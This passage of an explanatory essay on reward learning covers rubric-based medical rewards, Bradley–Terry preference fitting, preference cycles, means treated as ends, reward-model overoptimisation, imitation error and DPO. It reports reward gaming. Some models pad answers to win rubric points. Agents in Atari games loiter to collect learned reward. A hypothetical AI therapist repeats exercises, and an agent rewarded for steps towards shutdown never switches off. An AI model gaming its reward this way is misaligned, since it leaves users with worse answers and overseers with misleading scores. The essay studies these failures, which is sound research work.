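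The rubrics suggest why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding faults. It is much easier for a designer to list what a good answer should include than to list all the ways it could mislead or ramble. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the attributes missing from the proxy get worse. But Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not change the weights to see whether the harm disappeared, and they trained each configuration only once.

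They also found that the verifier can measure features wrongly, which a complete list of features would not solve. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of the weighted sum itself by training models on medical rubrics and scoring them in two ways. *Coverage* measures how well answers meet detailed criteria like those used in training. *Appropriateness* measures whether answers get the important decision right, using separate criteria written by physicians. Training with a weighted sum raised a four-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither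 of the physicians' criteria for that case.

In a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missed decision. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice subtracted only 0.9. An answer could therefore leave out the advice, mention an item and get a higher reward.

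The researchers then kept every criterion word for word but grouped the criteria, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. Since the criteria hadn't changed, omitted features can't account for that third of the loss. In writing tasks, however, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum. All the medical scores came from an AI judge, not clinicians.

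*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler change, which keeps the rubric but scores a random selection of its criteria during training. A model then can't count on any particular criterion earning points, but the change doesn't add criteria missing from the rubric. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrites each group of criteria as a single requirement and also adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is still a weighted sum, now over two to five compound features. The method raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

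## What people's comparisons of world states reveal

The other method in Turner's example is to elicit preferences. Developers typically show someone two states of the world, two short clips of an agent at work, or two answers from a chatbot, and ask which is better. Nobody can compare every pair, so developers fit a score to the choices they have and use it to judge cases nobody has compared. An agent trained on the score treats it as a utility or a reward. Whether that is safe depends on how the fitting turns choices into numbers and on what people had in mind when they chose.

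### From answers to scores

The standard formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option x a score s(x) and assumes that people choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one ahead by 3 wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring option wins.

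Suppose the traveller answers the same two questions from the holiday program a hundred times each, over many months. She picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 70 times and Cardiff over Bangkok 90 times. Bangkok's score is ln(70/30) = 0.85 higher than Amsterdam's, and Cardiff's is ln(90/10) = 2.20 higher than Bangkok's. If Amsterdam's score is 0, Bangkok's is 0.85 and Cardiff's is 3.04. The model predicts that she would choose Cardiff over Amsterdam about 95% of the time, although she has never compared the two.

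Real answers rarely fit any set of scores exactly, so developers look for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Each answer adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A choice given a 70% probability adds a penalty of 0.36, and one given 30% adds 1.20. In modern systems, a neural network calculates the score from the text or images, so it can score options that no one has seen. When the options are clips, developers usually assume that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards of the states in it, and fit those rewards.

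### Wavering and risk

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a preference from how often people choose the less preferred option. The standard gamble estimates it from the risks they will take, and the two methods can give different results. The scores above put Bangkok 0.85/3.04 = 0.28 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, whereas the standard gamble put it at 0.75. Offered Bangkok for certain or an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, a program with the fitted scores gambles, while one with the standard-gamble utilities takes Bangkok. The traveller's answers are consistent. She may find Amsterdam and Bangkok hard to compare because they differ in so many ways, and still be unwilling to risk ending up in Amsterdam.

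Easy comparisons cause the opposite problem. Suppose the program also offers the same trip to Bangkok with a $1 refund, and the traveller takes the refund 99 times out of 100. The gap between the scores with and without the refund is ln(99) ≈ 4.6, more than twice the gap between Cardiff and Bangkok. According to the fitted scores, she values a dollar more than twice as much as the difference between the cities.

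This happens in real feedback data. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of model from one generation and 1.12 for models from the same laboratory. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A correction with four to six parameters removed about half of the error on votes not used to fit it, but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The distortion therefore matters little to anyone who only wants a ranking, but an agent that has to weigh risks also needs the sizes of the gaps between options, which similarity distorts.

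The formula needs some inconsistency in a person's answers to determine the relative sizes of the gaps between options. If the traveller always prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, wider gaps always fit her answers better, and her answers don't determine how the gaps compare. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a version of this for learned rewards in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Perfectly consistent answers about clips, like a bare ranking of the three cities, can fail to determine whether an agent should take a risk.

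One way around this doesn't involve asking about lotteries. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that a long sequence of states can stand in for a lottery, with the share of time spent in each state replacing its probability. Instead of offering the traveller an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, the program could ask whether she prefers a long stay split equally between them to an equally long stay in Bangkok. But this works only if a sum of daily rewards can represent her preferences over long stays, which it can't if she likes variety for its own sake.

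Pooling answers adds another ambiguity, because the fitted gap doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from doubt within each of them. If 60 people out of 100 are certain that Cardiff is better and the other 40 are certain that Bangkok is, the gap is 0.41. It would also be 0.41 if all 100 were almost indifferent and leaned slightly towards Cardiff.

Knox and colleagues describe another gap in the information, which affects whether an agent will finish its task. If both clips in every comparison have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted answers unchanged. But the constant matters when the agent can end the task early. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the agent gains 1 point for each step it stays away, so it avoids the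 goal for good. Adding a constant to a utility function over whole histories doesn't change which histories the agent prefers, but adding a positive constant at every step favours longer histories. Developers often deal with this by making every task last a fixed number of steps.

### How consistent people's answers are

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random inconsistency but, like any utility function, can't represent a preference cycle. So it matters whether people's inconsistencies are random or systematic.

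The psychologist Amos Tversky reported systematic cycles in people's preferences in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky picked eight of eighteen students, whose answers in a trial session suggested cycles, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair. Most of them usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles. They usually took the more likely win when choosing between the two gambles at the ends of the range, where the difference in probability was obvious. Since Tversky selected his participants for this tendency, the experiment shows that cycles can occur but is weak evidence of how common they are.

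Michel Regenwetter and colleagues questioned even that in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky looked at what each person chose most of the time, and those majority choices can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive at every moment but change over time. For example, a traveller might have three equally common moods, each with one of the three rankings held by the family in the section on incoherent preferences. Her preferences would be transitive in every mood, but she would choose Amsterdam over Bangkok two times in three, and likewise Bangkok over Cardiff and Cardiff over Amsterdam.

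Changing moods can't explain every intransitive pattern of choices. Any single transitive ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so under any mixture of such rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. The moody traveller's add up to exactly 2. Someone who made each choice 80% of the time would reach 2.4, which no such mixture could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues ran tests like this on data from more than 20 studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

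*Preference reversals* are harder to explain away because they depend on how the question is put. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a bet likely to win a small prize and one unlikely to win a large prize, and later to name a selling price for each. In one pair from this research, the first bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the second had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The two bets' average payoffs are almost equal, at about $3.86 and $3.85. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the large-prize bet in every pair where they had chosen the other bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the study with real money in 1979 and still found reversals. A designer who asks people to rate outcomes may therefore get a different ordering from one who asks the same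 people to compare them.

Feedback on AI systems is often unstable, though the measurements are still rough. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers and judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where the first preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not much better than chance. The paper then tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should switch often on close calls, so the low figure alone is not evidence against the formula, but it does mean that a single recorded answer to a close question carries little information.

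*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for a related problem in two existing datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on such answers.) It counts a person as inconsistent when their scores for very similar questions and answers differ by at least 15 points. It reports systematic inconsistencies and argues that many recorded answers may not reflect stable preferences. Some of the differences could be deliberate, though, because the items are similar but not identical.

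Pooled answers can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are coherent, as the family's majority vote did. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes this point about the people who label training data, and proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the cycle, because it comes from the group's preferences rather than from sampling error.

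One response is to give up the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds of each comparison into a difference between two scores and a second term that can be cyclic. In the family's cycle, each winning city has odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of 0.69. The best Bradley–Terry scores for the three cities are equal, so the second term has to account for the whole cycle. If the family also preferred Dublin to each of the three at odds of 9 to 1, Dublin's score would be 2.20 higher than theirs, and the cycle would not change.

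Huang and colleagues prove that an earlier model, which used only the circular term, can't always represent an option that beats every member of a cycle. Their combined model did better than Bradley–Terry on a standard test of reward models, by 1.23% in one case. This is weak evidence that human preferences form cycles, since the circular term also gives the model more freedom to fit other patterns in the data.

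### States that people value for what they lead to

Coherent answers can still mislead an agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* begins with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

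In reinforcement learning, this is the difference between a state's *reward* and its *value*. The reward is what the state is worth in itself, and the value also includes what a person expects to follow from it. (When a task never ends, each later reward is measured relative to the long-run average to keep the total finite.) People asked which of two world states is better tend to think about what happens next, and so tend to compare values.

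The standard method of fitting such answers learns values as if they were rewards. Suppose two clips start in the same state s₀ and last for one transition, the first ending in state x and the second in state y. The person compares r(s₀) + V(x) with r(s₀) + V(y), where r is the reward and V is the value. The shared start cancels out, so the answer depends on V(x) − V(y). The standard method assumes that the person was adding up rewards, so it models the same answer as depending on r̂(x) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the learned reward. The best fit makes r̂(x) − r̂(y) equal to V(x) − V(y) for every pair.

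Theorem 2 of the paper states that if people choose in this way, the data is unlimited, and a chain of comparisons links every state to every other, then the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The method makes this mistake even if the person's beliefs about the future are entirely correct.

### An example with three states

The agent spends most of its time in a *common* state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with probability ε at each step and reaches an *instrumental* state, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move to the *goal*, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100.

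The person wants the agent to keep moving. If it does, one round takes an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 over these 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

The values follow from this average once we set the common state's value to 0. The goal gives a reward of 20, minus the average of 0.19, and then leads back to the common state, so its value is 19.81. The instrumental state gives −1, minus 0.19, and then leads to the goal, so its value is 18.63. By Theorem 2, these values are the learned rewards, up to a constant that makes no difference here.

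| What the agent does | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | −1 | 18.63 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the instrumental state and never leaves. It earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment. According to Theorem 3, this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is large enough. When ε is 1/100, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

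The same outcome can happen when the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. By Theorem 1, even a small share of value is enough if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers used here, the agent stops at the instrumental state once value makes up more than about 6% of the mixture.

The learned scores would be harmless if the agent moved to the available state with the highest score. It would then leave the instrumental state (18.63) for the goal (19.81), as the person wants. But when the agent adds up scores that already include the future, it is rewarded at every step for the prospect of reaching a goal it never gets closer to. So even if people's answers about world states are accurate, a designer can use them in a way that gives the agent the wrong incentive.

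For this mistake to do much harm, an environment must have two kinds of states. The first kind has a high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. The second kind has a high value and is easy to visit repeatedly, but its own reward is well below average. Without the long wait in the common state, for instance, the agent could collect the goal's reward so often that it would have much less incentive to stay one step short of the goal.

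Trained agents have shown this behaviour in video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent collected learned reward by moving back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adds a hypothetical case. Therapists who treat obsessive handwashing ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute at first, then for longer. An AI therapist trained on comparisons of session transcripts might learn to reward the short exercises themselves. A cured patient no longer needs sessions, so the AI would get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. By the same reasoning, if a person wants an agent to switch itself off, they will approve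 of each step towards that, and an agent rewarded for the steps has a reason to keep taking them without ever switching off.

The theorems about misalignment cover only the three-state example, and no general result is known yet for environments with the two properties. According to the paper, learned rewards in practice will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value. With clips longer than one transition, the fitted reward is some blend of the two that depends on which clips people saw. A designer who writes a reward function by hand can also reward means as ends, but only by deciding to, whereas the usual way of fitting people's comparisons does it automatically.

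### Separating what people want from what they believe

To recover the reward alone, a designer needs a better model of how people choose between clips. Researchers have compared three models, shown here for environments where each action has only one possible result.

| Model | What people compare |
|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards in the clip |
| Regret | The rewards in the clip, plus the value of its last state, minus the value of its first |
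| Bootstrapped return | The rewards in the clip, plus the value of its last state |

Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while in another clip a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty. The second has the lower regret because the driver did the best thing possible in a bad position, and most people would probably prefer it.

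Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Participants recruited online learned the rules and payoffs, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average penalty per answer, −ln P, was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. This means the models gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better, though both models left most of the variation unexplained. Agents trained with regret also performed well more often when there were few answers to learn from. With more answers, both methods produced agents that were close to optimal.

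The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. It also assumes that they judge decisions and not luck, so they would rate buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even if the ticket won. The experiment taught participants what everything was worth, so it tested how people judge progress towards a known goal. It couldn't show whether the method could be used to discover goals that only the participants knew.

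Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret model fails when people are wrong about the world. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right, and the person mistakenly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes out on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If an agent knows the grid has no such shortcut and assumes the person knows this too, it can explain the preference only by a large reward on the left.

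The proposed alternative is the bootstrapped return, which uses a value function that may be mistaken and that the learning method fits separately from the reward. When two clips start in the same state and the person's value estimates are correct, the bootstrapped return predicts the same answers as regret. If those estimates are wrong, the error goes into the fitted value function, not the reward.

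The three-state example shows how the data can separate reward from value. One clip starts in the common state and another starts in the instrumental state, and both then pass through the instrumental state to the goal. They end in the same place, so the value of the ending cancels out. The person prefers the first clip by exactly 1, the difference between the common state's reward of 0 and the instrumental state's reward of −1. A model that fits reward and value separately can learn from this that the instrumental state has negative reward, however much the person likes to see the agent there.

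Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it took roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips, a lot for 25 states, to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when values were larger relative to rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the method works if the model is right, but not whether real people choose this way.

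The assumptions are demanding. A reward function must be able to represent the person's preferences over endless futures. The person must judge every clip by imagining that the same process determines what comes next, and must believe that the clip has no lasting effect on that process. They must also perceive the states accurately. If people judge by regret and are wrong about how the world works, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover what they want.

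People often misperceive the states they compare. In an early experiment, developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. If a designer knows the viewer thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good.

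Lang and Forré describe a course of events by its features, and assume that a person's rating is a weighted sum of the features the person believes are present. In one example, the features of a piece of code are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A reviewer rates four pieces, one of which contains a security flaw that the reviewer misses. None of the ratings then depends on flaws, so a weight of +100 for flaws fits them as well as a weight of −100, and an agent could learn to write insecure code on purpose. If the reviewer also rates a fifth piece and notices a flaw in it, that rating determines the weight, which the designer can then apply to the flaw that the reviewer missed.

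The method works only if the designer knows which features matter to the person, how strongly each is present in every course of events, and what the person believes on seeing each example. In the main version of the theory, people also give exact ratings instead of choosing between options. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has all this knowledge. They prove that a less precise model of these things is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and the ratings leave no ambiguity within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical, and they offer this as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

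## Cloning human judgments and cloning human actions

Turner's phrase "behavioral cloning on elicited human preferences" could describe two different agents. One copies people's *judgments*, using a planner or reinforcement learner to find behaviour that scores highly under a preference model, which is fitted to people's comparisons. The other copies people's *actions*, using supervised learning to train a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that does what a person would probably have done, without any search for high scores.

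Suppose a travel agency builds two AI agents. It trains one to clone human judgments, using customers' comparisons of finished trips, and the other to clone human actions, using records of which tickets its staff buy at each step of a booking.

Marklund and colleagues call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and *deontological* if it evaluates actions directly, as training by imitation does. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas imitation requires people who can already do the task. Agents trained either way make mistakes, but the mistakes have different causes and lead to different behaviour.

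### How optimisation finds a preference model's errors

A preference model's score for a state is the state's true value plus some error. A state with a very high score usually has a high true value, a large positive error or both, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring state tends to pick one whose score is too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. If the true value X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

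expected true value = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the true values and the errors have equal variance, a trip with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. A longer search finds trips with higher scores, and on average half of each increase is error. The longer search never does harm on average, because the expected true value rises with the score.

Choosing the option with the highest score can do harm when the model is badly wrong about a few states. Suppose the true values of trips have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model scores 999 of every 1,000 trips correctly. The remaining trip is a listing for a closed hotel, with a score of 10 and a true value of −5. The booking program examines some trips at random and books the one with the highest score.

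| Trips examined | Chance of including a closed hotel | Average true value of the booked trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

Every row uses the same model. Only about one random pair in 500 includes a closed hotel, so the model would score almost perfectly on a test of random comparisons. A long enough search still finds its error on closed hotels.

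Marklund and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the learned reward has nothing to do with what people want. If a random, untrained network controls a humanoid robot's joints, the robot will probably fall over and lie there. If a superintelligent robot instead maximises the output of a random network that scores camera images, its competence makes it dangerous, because it will do everything it can to produce high-scoring images, which may look nothing like the world as we know it.

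### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring this effect with human judges would require a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

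They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the new policy had moved from the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gold score followed these curves:

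best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls as optimisation continues. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

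Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty for divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings. The gold score would have kept rising if the proxies' errors had been independent normal noise, so its decline shows that they were not.

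Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward satisfies

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so the best a designer can hope for is the best relevant answer among those 2M. The highest of many normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

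Like Marklund and colleagues' main bound, the proof assumes that the value of one answer gives no information about any other. Real reward models generalise, so the experiments are a fairer test. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, but √(ln M) fit significantly better for the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

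On this evidence, more data helps slowly, because √(ln M) rises by only 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln M. In best-of-n sampling, this means the number of candidate answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their tests used no human judges and only selected or reweighted answers from a language model, without training it further.

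In all this work the preference model is fixed before optimisation starts. A designer could instead keep collecting judgments of the states that the agent reaches. After the booking program had sent a few customers to closed hotels, their complaints would correct the errors in the model that the search had exploited. Marklund and colleagues consider such continual updating promising, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Updating also works only if people can survive and notice the early mistakes.

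### How errors build up in copied actions

An agent that copies actions does not search for its own errors, but one error can lead to another. Human drivers mostly stay in the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. If an agent trained on these recordings drifts towards the edge, it has little data on what to do there and is more likely to make another mistake.

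To see how much this can cost, suppose a task lasts H steps and the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it remains in states that the person would visit. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and loses one point at that step and at every later one. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1 points. Adding these up for every t gives

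expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1) ≈ ε·H(H + 1)/2

The approximation holds when εH is small. With ε at 0.001, the copy loses an average of 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss. If the copy could recover immediately from every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this informal argument and cites Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell's 2010 paper for a rigorous one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell also showed that the quadratic bound on the loss is tight, even in environments with only three states.

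One remedy is to collect data on the copy's mistakes. In DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the copy acts, an expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches, and the copy trains on those answers. The loss then grows in proportion to μH, where μ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road μ is small, because the expert can steer back. On a cliff road μ can be as large as H, so the loss can still grow quadratically. The method also takes a lot of the expert's time.

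Later, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the loss from plain behavioural cloning is at most of the order of |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of demonstrations. The bound still grows with H², but querying the expert during training doesn't improve the worst case.

Foster and colleagues removed one factor of H under certain conditions. They analysed copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which applies to each recorded action the same −ln P penalty that developers use to fit preference models. Over a whole demonstration, these penalties sum to −ln of the probability that the copy would choose every recorded action. Training therefore controls how closely the copy matches entire courses of action, whereas the older analysis counted mistakes one step at a time.

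With this loss, the shortfall grows only linearly with H if the expert is deterministic, the copy can represent the expert's policy, and the copy uses the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network normally does. If the total reward also has a fixed maximum regardless of the task's length, the shortfall doesn't depend on H. If the copy has separate parameters for each step, the shortfall can still grow quadratically with H, because the copy has to learn each step separately.

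In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not widen the gap between copy and expert. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. People are less consistent, and a driver may steer differently in the same position on different days. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth in the gap is unavoidable in general, but that linear growth is possible under a condition similar to DAgger's. How far we can trust a copy of a person on a long task therefore depends on how easily the task allows recovery from mistakes.

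### Habits without calculation

People save money, back up their files and buy refundable tickets, which are useful things to do for a wide range of purposes. A policy trained on their actions will do the same, about as often as they do. If the agency's staff buy the refundable ticket 70% of the time in some situation, the policy that best fits the records also buys it 70% of the time. A planner with a preference model would always buy whichever ticket it calculated had the higher expected score.

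The two agents also differ in situations that the records don't cover. If the airline starts letting customers exchange any ticket for free, the copy may go on paying extra for refundable tickets, while a planner that knows the new rule would stop. A planner might also discover a profitable trick that no member of staff has tried, such as reserving every seat on a flight to force the price up. The copy inherits the staff's instrumental habits, good and bad, but nothing in its training gives it a reason to work out new ones.

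This argument is based on the training objective, and no experiment described here tests it. It is weakest when the people in the records are planning. To predict what an experienced booker would do on an unfamiliar route, a model may have to work out the same things the booker would, so a very accurate copy might do some planning itself.

A system that doesn't copy human actions can also avoid optimisation at run time. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything while in use, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe. A frozen policy still differs from a copy of people's actions because its training favoured whatever scored highly, whether or not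 any person would have done it.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, lies between the two. It trains a language model on people's comparisons of answers by supervised learning, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. In that respect it resembles cloning, but its formula comes from an optimisation problem.

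The usual two-stage method first fits a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. It then trains a policy π to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this training. DPO combines the two stages.

1. For a given prompt, define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise can then be rewritten as β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).
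2. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence KL(π‖π*) is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*. So π* is the best policy.
3. Solving the definition for the reward gives r(x, y) = β·ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·ln Z(x).
4. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term β·ln Z(x) cancels.

The remaining term is the *implicit reward*, r̂(x, y) = β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

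The traveller's choices between cities gave scores of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.85 for Bangkok and 3.04 for Cardiff. If the reference program suggests each city equally often, the trained program suggests them with these probabilities:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4% | 10% | 86% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |

When β is 1, the program suggests Cardiff nine times as often as Bangkok, copying the ratio in the traveller's own choices. When β is 0.5, the ratio is 81 to 1, and as β approaches zero the program almost always suggests Cardiff, as a maximiser would. If the reference program suggests both cities equally often, lowering β therefore moves the program from copying her choices towards optimising.

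The two-stage method gives the same probabilities in this example. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) examine more generally when the two methods perform equally well. They assume at first that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, that data is unlimited and that training finds the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, equal performance depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy can represent π*.

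| What the models can represent | Which method does at least as well |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and π* | Equal |
| The true reward but not π* | Two-stage |
| π* but not the true reward | DPO |
| Neither, with matching limits | Equal |
| Neither, where one model is strictly more expressive | Depends on the case |

"Matching limits" means that the reward functions available to the reward model are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, apart from constants.

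When the policy is too limited but the reward model isn't, the two-stage method learns the correct reward and then finds the best available policy. DPO fits the policy that best explains people's choices, which may not be the available policy with the best balance of reward and divergence. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy during training doesn't always close this gap. When only the reward model is too limited, the two-stage method loses information in its first stage that it can't recover in the second.

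Limited data creates a further difference. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To give an early token the right probability, it must account for how good the possible continuations are. DPO therefore has to learn something like the value of each partial answer, while a reward model only has to score finished ones.

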